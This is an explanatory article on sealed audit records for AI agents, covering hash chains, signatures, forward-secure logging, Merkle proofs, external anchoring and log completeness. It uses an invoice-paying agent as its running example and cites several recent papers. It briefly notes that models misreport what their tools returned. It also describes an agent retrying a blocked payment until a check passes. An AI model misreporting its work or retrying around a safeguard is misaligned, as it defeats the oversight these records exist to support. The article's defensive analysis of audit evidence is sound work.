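# Audit trails and cryptographic sealing for AI agent actions: what provenance records can and cannot prove

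## What is a sealed record of an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a task in steps using tools such as email, a browser or a payment system. A sealed record is a log of those steps with cryptographic values attached, so that someone checking it later can detect changes. Companies that run agents have begun to offer these records to customers and auditors as evidence of which model ran, who approved a payment or whether a safety check took place. How reliable this evidence is depends a good deal on who wrote the record and who could have altered it since.

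### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A model on its own turns input into output. To send an email or move money, it needs a harness, the software that runs it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the run must stop.

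To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and its arguments (the details the tool needs). The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model as new input. In an example from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, the tool's name is "get_weather", the argument is Paris and the result is "rainy, 57°F". For a payment, the arguments are an amount and an account number, and the result is the bank's response.

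Every tool call goes through the harness, so it is the obvious place to keep the log, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging each step as a standard function of the harness. A log from the harness is better evidence than the model's account of its work, because models misreport what their tools returned. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that issues a signed receipt for each tool call. If the model's output lists five search results when the tool returned three, the receipt shows the error. But the organisation that deploys the agent (the operator) controls the harness, so the log is independent of the model but not of the operator.

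### What one record holds

Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them through the firm's bank. One morning it pays four, of 20, 45, 60 and 12 euros. Before each payment the harness compares the supplier's account number with a list, and any payment above 50 euros needs the office manager's approval. A bare version of the record would look like this:

| Entry | Time | Tool call | Account check | Approval | Result |
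|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | pay 20 euros | passed | not needed | bank accepted |
| 2 | 09:03 | pay 45 euros | passed | not needed | bank accepted |
| 3 | 09:10 | pay 60 euros | passed | office manager, 09:09 | bank accepted |
| 4 | 09:11 | pay 12 euros | passed | not needed | bank accepted |

A fuller entry would add the payee's account number, the model's name and version, and the prompt (the text the model received). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans the agent rejected and the influence of documents it looked up.

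No settled standard specifies what a sealed record must contain. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, the outcome and a level of trust, but it is an Internet-Draft, a non-binding working document. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examined another draft, on agent authorization, and found that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. If an agent paid an invoice, a record with only those fields could show that it requested a payment, but not the amount or the payee.

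Some recorders keep only a fingerprint of the arguments, so that personal data and passwords stay out of the log. An auditor can then confirm that a given invoice matches the entry, but must first get the invoice from somewhere else, often from the operator.

### The cryptographic parts

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value that a public formula computes from any data. With the common formula SHA-256, the hash is always 64 characters long, whether the data are one payment or a whole year's log. Changing 60 euros to 61 produces a completely different hash. Anyone can compute a hash, since the formula involves no secret.

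In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes a 45 to 54 in entry 2 of a four-entry log, the hash stored in entry 3 no longer matches, and they would have to rewrite entries 3 and 4 to hide the change.

Only the holder of a secret, the private key, can produce a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signature therefore ties an entry to a key, and to a person or company only as far as one knows who had the key. Diagrid, the largest contributor to one of the products described below, argues that a trustworthy history needs both a verifiable signer and protection against later changes, and that signing alone does not provide that protection. If somebody deletes one of four separately signed entries, the other three signatures remain valid and do not reveal that an entry is missing. "Seal" covers a hash chain,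 a signature, or the two combined.

Claims about which software or model ran often involve two further terms. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. An attestation is a statement, signed by that hardware, about which software was loaded into the enclave. Attestation matters because an operator's own signature on the statement "we ran model X" adds little to the operator's word. Vendors use the term loosely, though. Dapr, one of the products below, uses it for a statement signed by software without an enclave.

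### Who wants the record, and who might alter it

The operator has the most uses for a record and also the best reason to change it. It needs the log to find faults and, increasingly, to win customers. "Vendors volunteer because it closes deals," Brian Kuan, who wrote a recording tool called halo-record, said in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. But if the 60 euros in entry 3 went to a fraudster, the operator may have to cover the loss, and it holds the only copy of the evidence. Kuan, posting as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, called vendors' logs "editable and partisan" because the vendor decides what goes in, how long it stays and who may delete it. Making the log append-only does not solve this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that such a log can reveal tampering and still leave everyone dependent on the operator who runs it.

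"The operator" is also more than one person. An office manager who approved a bad payment without reading it, or an engineer who switched off the account check for an afternoon, may want to alter an entry that their employer would rather keep unchanged.

The customer, meaning whoever gives the operator money or data, wants to know what the agent did with it. Today, when a customer's security team asks, the vendor typically answers with a paragraph it wrote about itself. An honest operator also has a reason to want a seal, because a customer seeking a refund might edit its own copy of the log.

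The developer, the company that trained the model, wants to know whether the model or the operator's harness caused a failure, and would prefer that it was the harness. The developer seldom holds the record unless it runs the agent itself, and then it also has the operator's motives.

Auditors, regulators and courts examine an agent's actions afterwards, mostly from records that others kept. An auditor wants evidence that does not originate with the party under audit. A regulator wants to see whether the operator met a legal duty, such as the requirement in Article 12 of the EU AI Act that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events. A court has to decide who bears a loss, possibly years later, so it must establish who made the record and whether it has been altered. Diagrid's *What's New in Dapr 1.18* gives the sequence of approvals on a loan and the checks that ran before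 a payment as typical subjects for such inquiries. Auditors, regulators and courts have no obvious motive to falsify the log, but an intruder who has broken into the operator's systems will want to remove the traces. This is the case in which the operator and everyone else share an interest in keeping the log intact.

### Six different claims

Operators tend to run several claims together. One of the six common claims that Zhao analyses is "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof", which is at least two claims, with different evidence for each. Pulled apart, the claims that people make on the strength of sealed records come to roughly these:

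| Claim | What it means for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The entries are unchanged | Entry 3 read "60 euros" when the harness wrote it, and still does |
| No entry is missing | The agent made these four payments and no fifth |
| This person approved | The office manager agreed to this amount for this payee, before the payment |
| This model ran | The model named in the entry really produced the tool call |
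| This check ran | The harness did compare the account number with the list |
| The system is safe | The agent will not pay a forged invoice next week |

A seal bears directly only on the first. The others are about how the log relates to events outside it, and the last is a prediction. One can also be false while another is true. For example, all four entries may be intact even though a fifth payment was never logged, or the account check may have run correctly against a list that already contained the fraudster.

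Some of these claims are too vague to test. Zhao borrows a rule from professional auditing, where a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is obtainable. On this approach, a claim about an agent is auditable once somebody has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. "A person approves large payments" is also too vague, but it can be narrowed to "every payment above 50 euros in March had the office manager's prior approval for that amount and payee." An auditor could test that claim against the bank's statement and a log of approvals that the agent does not write.

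### What is on offer

Three products from 2026 roughly show the range of sealed records. They differ in who holds the signing key, and each product's maker has advertised more than its own documentation supports.

Asqav is a software package that signs each of an agent's actions, links the signed entries in a hash chain and adds a timestamp from an outside service. Signing happens on a server, so the key never enters the agent's runtime, according to Haystack, an AI application framework that offers Asqav as an add-on. With Asqav's cloud service, only a hash and a few labels leave the operator's machines by default. Developers can also set rules that block certain actions or require several approvals for a critical one. At launch, the project's author, João André Gomes Marques, told Help Net Security that if someone alters an entry or "tries to omit one, the chain breaks and verification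 fails".

The part about omission does not hold in general, and Gomes Marques withdraws it in his later specification, *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (2026), which states that a chain does not show an action if nobody created a receipt for it. Asqav's package page now lists what a receipt does not prove, beginning with "Not that the action ran, or ran once". A receipt records a decision and the data that passed through. For the invoice agent, a valid receipt for 60 euros would not show whether the money left the account, and a retry would produce a second receipt.

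Dapr is open-source software for running applications made up of many services. Version 1.18, released in June 2026, can sign the history of a workflow, a business process with defined steps, some of which agents may carry out. *Bringing attestation, provenance, and tamper-evident execution history to workflows and AI agents* (2026), the announcement from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Dapr, gives the example of a bank whose transfer system accepts requests only from approved payment workflows, so nobody can skip the fraud checks by calling it directly. Yaron Schneider, Diagrid's chief technology officer, told Techzine that organisations need to prove what happened "in a way that's tamper-proof".

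Dapr's documentation page *Workflow history signing* describes only tamper detection, in a preview feature that is off unless the operator enables it. A helper process beside each application signs new events in batches. Dapr checks the whole chain whenever it loads the workflow, and stops a running workflow if it finds tampering. This is useful against an intruder who has got into the database, but it does less for an outsider who distrusts the operator, because in a default installation the signing keys' certificates come from an authority that Dapr sets up inside the operator's own system.

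Halo-record, Kuan's package, is the simplest of the three. It writes tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals into a hash-chained file that anyone can check without an account or a key. Kuan told Help Net Security that adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. The package page advertises "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit", but also warns that the operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain". Detecting this requires a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

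A chain that the operator holds alone does not prove that nobody edited or reordered the entries, although the page still says it does. If the chain involves no secret, whoever can recompute it after deleting a day can also recompute it after changing an amount. A reader of brian_kuan's announcement asked why the holder could not edit the entries and re-seal them in this way. Kuan in effect conceded the point, replying that the protection comes from publishing the hashes on a schedule to somebody else.

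## Which changes to a record does a seal expose?

Kuan concedes that the protection comes from hashes held by someone else. This is true of every hash chain that uses no secret. The invoice agent's four payments are enough to show this, with a hash small enough to calculate by hand.

### A chain worked by hand

The toy formula below stands in for SHA-256. It is insecure, but it links the entries in the same way. The chain starts at 1, and then

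new hash = (31 × previous hash + amount) mod 97

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. For the first payment, 31 × 1 + 20 gives 51. For the second, 31 × 51 + 45 gives 1,626, which leaves a remainder of 74. The table shows the whole chain, and the same chain after somebody changes the second payment from 45 to 54 euros and recomputes everything after it.

| Entry | Amount | Hash | Altered amount | Recomputed hash |
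|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 51 | 20 | 51 |
| 2 | 45 | 74 | 54 | 83 |
| 3 | 60 | 26 | 60 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 42 | 12 | 58 |

If a bookkeeper changes the 45 to 54 and does nothing else, entry 2 has 54 euros beside a stored hash of 74, but anyone who repeats the calculation gets 83. This shows that the chain is broken at entry 2. Deleting entry 2 can also be detected, because entry 3 contains 74 as the hash of its predecessor and the entry now in front of it has 51. Swapping the first two payments would produce hashes of 76 and 48 where the record has 51 and 74.

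A more careful bookkeeper also replaces the stored hashes with 83, 14 and 58. Every link is now valid, and the file is indistinguishable from an honest record of a 54-euro payment. Only a witness outside the firm that wrote down "4 entries, hash 42" on the day can expose the change. The witness doesn't need the amounts, but it cannot tell from that one value which entry changed. If it had also stored "2 entries, hash 74", the altered record's hash at that point would not match, which would narrow the search to the first two payments.

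Removing entries from the end of the record takes no calculation. Without the fourth payment, the three remaining hashes, 51, 74 and 26, still form a valid chain. The witness's note also exposes this change. The number of entries matters because an honest record keeps growing. If the firm presents six entries next week, the auditor recomputes the hash after the fourth and compares it with 42.

The toy formula is insecure because it is easy to find different payments with the same hash. Adding 97 euros to any amount leaves the remainder unchanged, so a second payment of 142 euros also gives 74. A less obvious forgery changes the 45 to 54 and the 60 to 72. The hash after entry 3 is still 26 and the last hash is still 42, so even the witness cannot detect the change. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has published a way of finding two inputs that share one.

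### Signatures, shared keys and stolen keys

If the hashes are signed, recomputing them is useless without the private key. An intruder in the firm's database can work out 83, 14 and 58 but cannot sign them. Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so a signature on the latest hash covers them all, and a recorder such as Dapr can sign in batches. Signing does little to reveal that entries have been deleted from the end of the record. If the harness signed the hash after every payment, its signature on 26 was genuine at 09:10 and remains genuine after somebody deletes the fourth entry.

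The holder of the signing key can also sign an altered version of a record. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a recorder of the same name that combines signatures, outside timestamps and an append-only log. Before claiming any guarantee, the paper lists what a verifier has to trust. The list includes the recording software, the timestamp service and, above all, the keyholder, who can sign a false record that no later check will detect. As with Dapr, the firm's signature protects a customer against the firm only if somebody else holds the key or an earlier hash.

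Some recorders instead use a message authentication code, usually HMAC, which is a hash computed from the entry and a secret key. It takes much less computation than a signature. The verifier checks the code by repeating the calculation with the same key, so anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. If the firm gives its auditor the key, a court could not tell from the code which of them wrote an entry.

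Two designs keep an auditor who checks a log from altering it undetected. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an auditor can check entries without being able to write them. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik) describes a version that keeps the codes, which take less computation. The logging machine computes two codes over the same log from different starting keys. The auditor receives one key, and a trusted server keeps the other for a final check. An auditor who rewrote an entry could produce a matching first code but not a matching second one, so the server's check would expose the change.

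A thief who obtains a private signing key can sign anything its owner could, and so can alter past entries. The thief can change the 45, recompute the chain and sign it again from the second entry on. Cancelling the key afterwards helps only if a verifier can tell which signatures were made before the theft. For that, the verifier needs a hash or timestamp that was sent off the machine before the key was stolen, because the thief can write any date inside an entry.

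### Protecting earlier entries from a later break-in

Forward-secure sealing limits the damage by changing the key after every entry, so a key an intruder finds today does not work on yesterday's entries. Bellare and Yee were the first to define this property for logs, in 1997. Later work mostly builds on the scheme in Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps.

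The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a code over the new hash. It then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one. Hashing works in only one direction, so nobody can recover the old key from the new one. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can derive all the others and check the whole log.

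Suppose an intruder takes over the invoice agent's server just after the third payment. The intruder finds the key for entry 4 and can write anything from that entry on. To change the 45 in entry 2 without detection, they would need a key that no longer exists on the machine. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion later but cannot prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

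The protection is also weaker at the end of the log than it looks. Ma and Tsudik describe two attacks on the scheme. In a truncation attack, the intruder deletes the most recent entries, which are the most likely to show how the break-in happened. The remaining codes are still valid because each covers only the entries up to its own position, and the trusted machine has no record of how many entries there should be. Schneier and Kelsey had included a special closing entry, which an intruder without the old keys cannot forge at an earlier point. If that entry is missing after the log should have closed, the truncation is exposed. But an agent's log may stay open for months, and until it closes, a truncated log looks like the log of an idle agent.

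The other attack exploits a shortcut in checking. Schneier and Kelsey had reasoned that a correct code on one hash in the chain also authenticates everything before it, so an auditor could have the trusted machine check only the latest code. Ma and Tsudik show that this fails after a break-in. The intruder changes the 45 to 54, recomputes the hashes and leaves the old codes unchanged. When the fourth payment comes, the intruder uses the right key to compute a valid code over the falsified chain. An auditor who checks only this last code accepts the log. The code on entry 2 is now wrong, but nobody notices until the trusted machine receives the full log and checks each code.

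Their remedy is to combine all the codes or signatures into one as the log grows and erase the individual ones. An intruder can then keep the combined signature or discard it and start afresh, but cannot remove the last few entries from it. However, checking one payment then requires checking the whole log. Keeping the individual signatures for convenience would make truncation possible again, because anyone could combine the first three into a valid signature for a shorter log. The scheme needs a further modification in that case.

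How well these schemes protect an AI agent's records depends on who might tamper with them. All the schemes assume that the logging machine deletes its old keys. An intruder who arrives later cannot undo the deletion, but an operator planning to cheat can keep a copy of the starting key, or a backup of the combined signature from before a payment it wants to hide. An agent also may not need the technique at all. Schneier and Kelsey designed theirs for devices that are rarely online, such as electronic wallets, and remarked that with a reliable, permanent connection one would simply send each entry to the trusted machine as it is written. An agent that reaches its model and its bank over a network usually has such a connection. Finding someone to receive the entries whom both the operator and its customers trust is harder.

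### Showing one entry out of a million

To check one payment against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link from that payment to the end. This is slow for a log of a million entries, and it requires giving the auditor data about payments they have no need to see. A Merkle tree avoids both problems.

Each of the four payments is hashed separately. The first two hashes are then hashed together, as are the last two, and the two results are hashed into a single value called the root. To show that the 60-euro payment belongs to this root, the firm hands over the payment, the hash of the fourth payment and the combined hash of the first two. The auditor hashes the payment, hashes the result together with the fourth payment's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of the first two, and compares the outcome with the root. If anybody has changed the 60, the outcome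 differs from the root.

A membership proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one. A log of a million entries, slightly less than 2²⁰, therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits Crosby and Wallach with the efficient version for growing logs, which also provides short consistency proofs. A consistency proof shows that today's larger tree still contains everything in yesterday's, and a witness who kept yesterday's root can check this without seeing any entries.

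*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses this structure to let an operator disclose part of a log. The recorder builds the tree from short event records, each with a hash of the event's full content, and encrypts the content separately under one key per event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The arrangement relies on cooperation, because the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, and an auditor who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

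A Merkle root has the same weakness as the last hash of a chain. Whoever controls the log can change the record of a payment and compute a new tree with valid membership proofs. To detect the change, an auditor needs the original root from somewhere the operator could not alter it.

### Timestamps, public logs and blockchains

Anchoring means storing a root or the latest hash outside the operator's control. The simplest case is the witness with its note of "4 entries, hash 42", a job the firm's accountant could do with a notebook. The other methods are mostly meant to reduce reliance on one such person.

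In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed a service that would certify when a digital document existed. They worried that the service might backdate a document for a friend, so each certificate includes a hash linked to the preceding customers' requests. A false date would then contradict certificates that other people already hold. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a similar method for logs, in which machines exchange their latest hashes and each records the other's in its own log. If a supplier's system had recorded the hash 74 from the invoice agent after the second payment, the firm could no longer change the 45 on its own.

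The usual form today is simpler. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, an operator sends a hash of the record to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. The timestamp shows that the record existed by then, but not that it was the only version, because the authority signs whatever hash it receives. An operator could have both the record that ends in 42 and the one that ends in 58 stamped within the same minute.

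An operator who keeps two versions of a record can give one to the customer and the other to the tax auditor. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork. Each version is a valid chain with valid signatures, so neither party can detect the deception by checking only its own copy. Separate witnesses do not help if each party has its own, because the operator can send each witness a different version. The parties can discover the deception only by comparing versions, which requires an outside source that gives everyone the same answer when they look up the same record. If the operator signed both versions, the two signatures together are evidence against it.

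Certificate Transparency is the largest working example of such a place. Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that an encryption key belongs to a given website. In 2011 an intruder compromised one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and malicious certificates appeared under its name. Website owners then had no dependable way to find out that an authority had issued a certificate for their site. Engineers at Google responded with a system of public, append-only logs, built as Merkle trees, where anyone can look for certificates issued in their name. The first log opened in 2013. Since 2018 Chrome has required every new certificate to be in such logs, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue.

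A log can also equivocate, showing one tree to browsers and another to website owners. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that Certificate Transparency identified this danger and proposed that clients compare what they had received from the logs, but left the mechanism for later. Syta and colleagues proposed one solution, in which a group of independent witnesses jointly signs each new state of the log and clients refuse any state without those signatures. NovaFabric has adopted this for its own log. A working group of the IETF, the organisation behind most internet standards, is extending the general approach beyond certificates in a project called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). In its design, an issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service enters it in an append-only log and returns a receipt, which accompanies the statement as proof that it was registered.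 The statement could concern a software package or, in principle, an agent's record for the day.

Public blockchains remove the single log operator. The Agent Flight Recorder groups events into batches and computes a Merkle root for each batch. It hashes that root together with the previous batch's value and writes the 32-byte result to a blockchain. A missing batch leaves a gap in this outer chain, and everyone who looks up an entry sees the same value.

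| Anchor | What one has to trust | Does it expose two versions? |
|---|---|---|
| A single witness | That the witness is independent of the operator and keeps its notes | Only if all parties ask the same witness |
| Linked timestamps | That other customers keep their certificates and would compare them | Only if the parties compare certificates |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority's key and its clock | No |
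| Transparency log, including SCITT | The log's operator, or the witnesses who sign its states | Yes, if everyone sees the same state of the log |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running and does not reverse its history | Yes, once it is clear which entries are the operator's |

Because of the condition in the last row, disputing parties still have to agree on something in advance, even though Bindschaedler and colleagues present the blockchain as the one anchor that needs no prior agreement. Their verification procedure requires the verifier to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator publishes that separately, for example in a signed document. An operator with a second, undisclosed account could anchor a second history there. Agreeing on an account is still a smaller requirement than agreeing on a company to trust. If two conflicting anchors appear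 under the same account, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

An anchor also preserves only the hash. If the operator loses the log, or claims to have lost it, the blockchain shows that a record existed but can't be used to recover its contents. Someone outside the operator's organization has to hold a copy of the entries, or at least have a right to demand them.

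### The time before the anchor

An anchor cannot expose changes made after an event but before the record's hash reaches an outside party. If the invoice agent's witness receives a hash at five in the afternoon, the office has had nearly eight hours to change the morning's payments, and the hash will match the changed version. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* states that an anchor shows the record existed no later than the anchor time. It does not show how much earlier the record was created. The order of entries on a blockchain may also differ from the order of events, because fees and network delays affect which entry arrives first. If the order of an approval and a payment is in dispute, the sequence has to come from the log's own numbering.

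Anchoring more often narrows the interval but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated this tradeoff for 100,000 events arriving at one per second. They measured the computing charge of their anchoring program over 100 transactions on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed prices for Ethereum and for a cheaper network that runs on top of it.

| Events per anchor | Open interval | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
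|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At the lower prices, cost doesn't justify a long interval. However, these figures depend heavily on the assumption of one event per second. The invoice agent makes four payments in a morning. If it makes only those four each day and the recorder anchors after every hundred payments, the first would wait 25 working days to be anchored. An agent that acts rarely should anchor at fixed time intervals, and one that moves money should perhaps anchor before each payment goes out.

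The operator usually decides when to anchor, so it can delay anchoring and alter the record first. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that somebody monitor whether anchors arrive regularly. A fixed schedule makes such monitoring much easier, because a witness who expects a hash at five every day can notice when one is missing. If the schedule is irregular, the operator can explain away any delay. Certificate Transparency logs can also delay adding a certificate, but they first return a signed promise to include it within 24 hours.

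### Two experiments with tampering

The Agent Flight Recorder paper shows what each layer contributes by adding the layers one at a time. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events of the kind an agent produces, such as file edits, database queries and approvals. They recorded it in five configurations: an ordinary text log, a log with a fixed structure for each event, that log with a hash chain, the chain with a Merkle tree over every 100 events, and the full system with anchoring. They then tampered with the log by editing an event, deleting one, swapping events or creating a fork, and tried each change at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its very end. The table gives the number of positions at which the recorder's verifier detected the tampering.

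| Tampering | Ordinary or structured log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes only to the final event, because no later event contains its hash, as in the three-entry invoice log. The Merkle layer caught those changes because the recorder had already sealed a hash of the event in the tree for its batch. To test forks, the team recorded a second history with a separate recorder and compared it with the roots that the first had anchored. Every forked batch had a different root. Without the anchored roots, the team could not have detected the forks, because both histories were consistent.

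The fork results are the most informative because they show that anchoring can expose what no amount of hashing on the operator's machine can. The Merkle layer's 10 out of 10 means less. The chain could have scored 9 out of 10 only if the simulated attacker left the later hashes alone, because an attacker who recomputed them would have escaped the chain at every position. Someone who controlled the machine could recompute the tree as well. It also helped that the log had 10,000 events, a multiple of the 100-event batch size, so the final event fell in a finished batch. If the log had stopped at 10,050, only the chain would have protected the last 50 events until their batch closed. According to the paper, the detection figures come from a single run, and catching an intruder who cuts off the end of the log requires copies on another machine.

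Recording cost very little. The team timed each configuration over 30 runs of 10,000 events:

| Configuration | Median time per event | Time at the 99th percentile | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 20.3 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Structured log | 6.0 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 476 bytes |
| Hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 77 microseconds | 477 bytes |
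| Chain and Merkle tree | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| With anchoring | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

Compared with an ordinary log, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's summary describes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as added, but those are totals. The slow cases in the last two rows occur at every hundredth event, when the recorder builds the tree and, in the full system, signs the blockchain transaction. A replay of 38 events from five real coding-agent runs gave a similar result, with about 14 microseconds added. Even 30 milliseconds is short compared with a typical language model call, so speed is hardly a reason to leave a log unsealed.

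The team also planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search of the ordinary log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured log returned just that one. The improvement came from the fixed structure, not from hashes or blockchains. The experiment did not include a log with signed summaries or RFC 3161 timestamps, so it doesn't show whether a blockchain is worth the trouble compared with those. The paper recommends cheaper means where the parties already agree on an auditor.

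Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, reports a larger number of trials that test less. The paper proposes an Accountability Proof Block, a record that a named person signs when deciding whether an agent that has halted may continue. The software stores these blocks in a log, and each entry has an HMAC computed from a secret key, the entry's number and content, and the code of the entry before. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, a hundred times each:

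- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and copying the forgery into the second entry, so that the two appear to link up

The verifier detected all 500.

The design of HMAC made this result almost certain. In every trial the attacker lacked the secret key, and without it the chance of guessing a valid code for a changed entry is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Deleting or swapping entries leaves codes that no longer match the neighbouring entries. Repeating each attack a hundred times therefore adds almost no evidence beyond the first trial. The trials do establish that the program performs the checks it is supposed to, which is useful because a programmer can easily forget one. Much the same applies to a separate experiment in the paper, in which the verifier rejected all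 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse signed blocks.

The trials left out the hard cases. None gave the attacker the key, although the program that writes the log needs it to compute the codes. An intruder who controls that program could remove a block recording a manager's refusal to let the agent continue, then recompute the codes of all later blocks. The manager's signature would prevent the intruder from forging a different decision, but not from deleting the real one. No trial removed the last entry either, and the nine remaining entries would have passed every check if one had.

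## Does the record contain everything the agent did?

Suppose the harness never writes an entry for the 45-euro payment. The agent pays 20, 45, 60 and 12 euros as before, but the record holds only 20, 60 and 12. With the toy formula, the hashes are 51, 89 and 55. Every link is valid, because the harness computed the chain over these three entries from the start. The witness doesn't expose the omission either, because it noted "3 entries, hash 55" at the end of the morning and the record still matches that note.

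The firm's bank statement lists four debits that add up to 137 euros, but the payments in the record add up to 92. Anyone who has both can see that 45 euros are missing from the record and look for the payment without an entry.

Failing to record an action is a different problem from deleting its entry, although Help Net Security's article on Halo-record offers a witness as the remedy for both. A witness can't detect an unrecorded action, because it receives only hashes of what the harness recorded.

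### Occurrence and completeness

Accountants distinguish between occurrence and completeness when auditing a set of books. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place, and completeness means that the books contain every transaction they should. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists both terms from ISA 315, an international auditing standard.

To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry, such as the 60 euros, and looks for outside evidence that the payment happened. To test completeness, the auditor starts with outside evidence, such as a bank statement or a supplier's confirmation, and looks for the matching entry. An auditor who started only from the invoice agent's log could confirm all three entries and never learn of the 45 euros.

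A log can also have an entry for every action and still contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that the log records, from fidelity, the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. The paper shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log holds. If no entry names the payee, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent paid only approved suppliers.

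According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools most often leave out an agent's retries and refusals. Suppose the agent first tried to send the 60 euros to an unknown account and the account check blocked it. The agent then tried again with a listed account and got the office manager's approval. A log of completed payments would show one approved payment to a known supplier, so the auditor could not tell whether the payment was routine or the agent had kept trying until something passed.

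When such a log has no entry for a step, an auditor can't tell whether the step didn't happen or the harness didn't record it. Nian and colleagues suggest markers at the start and end of each phase, but they treat the problem as open, and the harness would write those markers too. Numbering the entries has the same weakness unless something other than the harness assigns the numbers. After a run, an auditor can gather the evidence that survives in different systems, but can't recreate evidence that no system captured.

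### Why the agent's own log cannot settle the matter

Zhao turns the problem into a proof. The claims in question have the form "every payment above 50 euros in March had the office manager's prior approval", that is, every action of some kind met a stated policy. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records, and the rule returns one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one such action broke the policy.
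- Supported, if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one conforms.
- Undecidable in all other cases, in which the auditor names the record that is missing.

The model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. This party may leave out an action but never logs one it did not take. An independent writer, which the audited party does not control, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records. For the invoice agent, the bank would be an independent writer.

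A "world" is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left behind. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where it is false. Here are two worlds for the invoice agent:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made | 20, 45, 60, 12 | 20, 45, 60, 12, 80 |
| Approvals given | for the 60 | for the 60 |
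| Agent's log | 20, 45, 60, 12 | 20, 45, 60, 12 |
| Witness's note | 4 entries, hash 42 | 4 entries, hash 42 |
| Bank statement | four debits | five debits |
| Claim about March | true | false |

A rule that reads only the log and the witness's note gets the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". This is the full proof of Lemma 1 in Zhao, which applies to any two worlds that leave the same records but differ in whether the claim is true.

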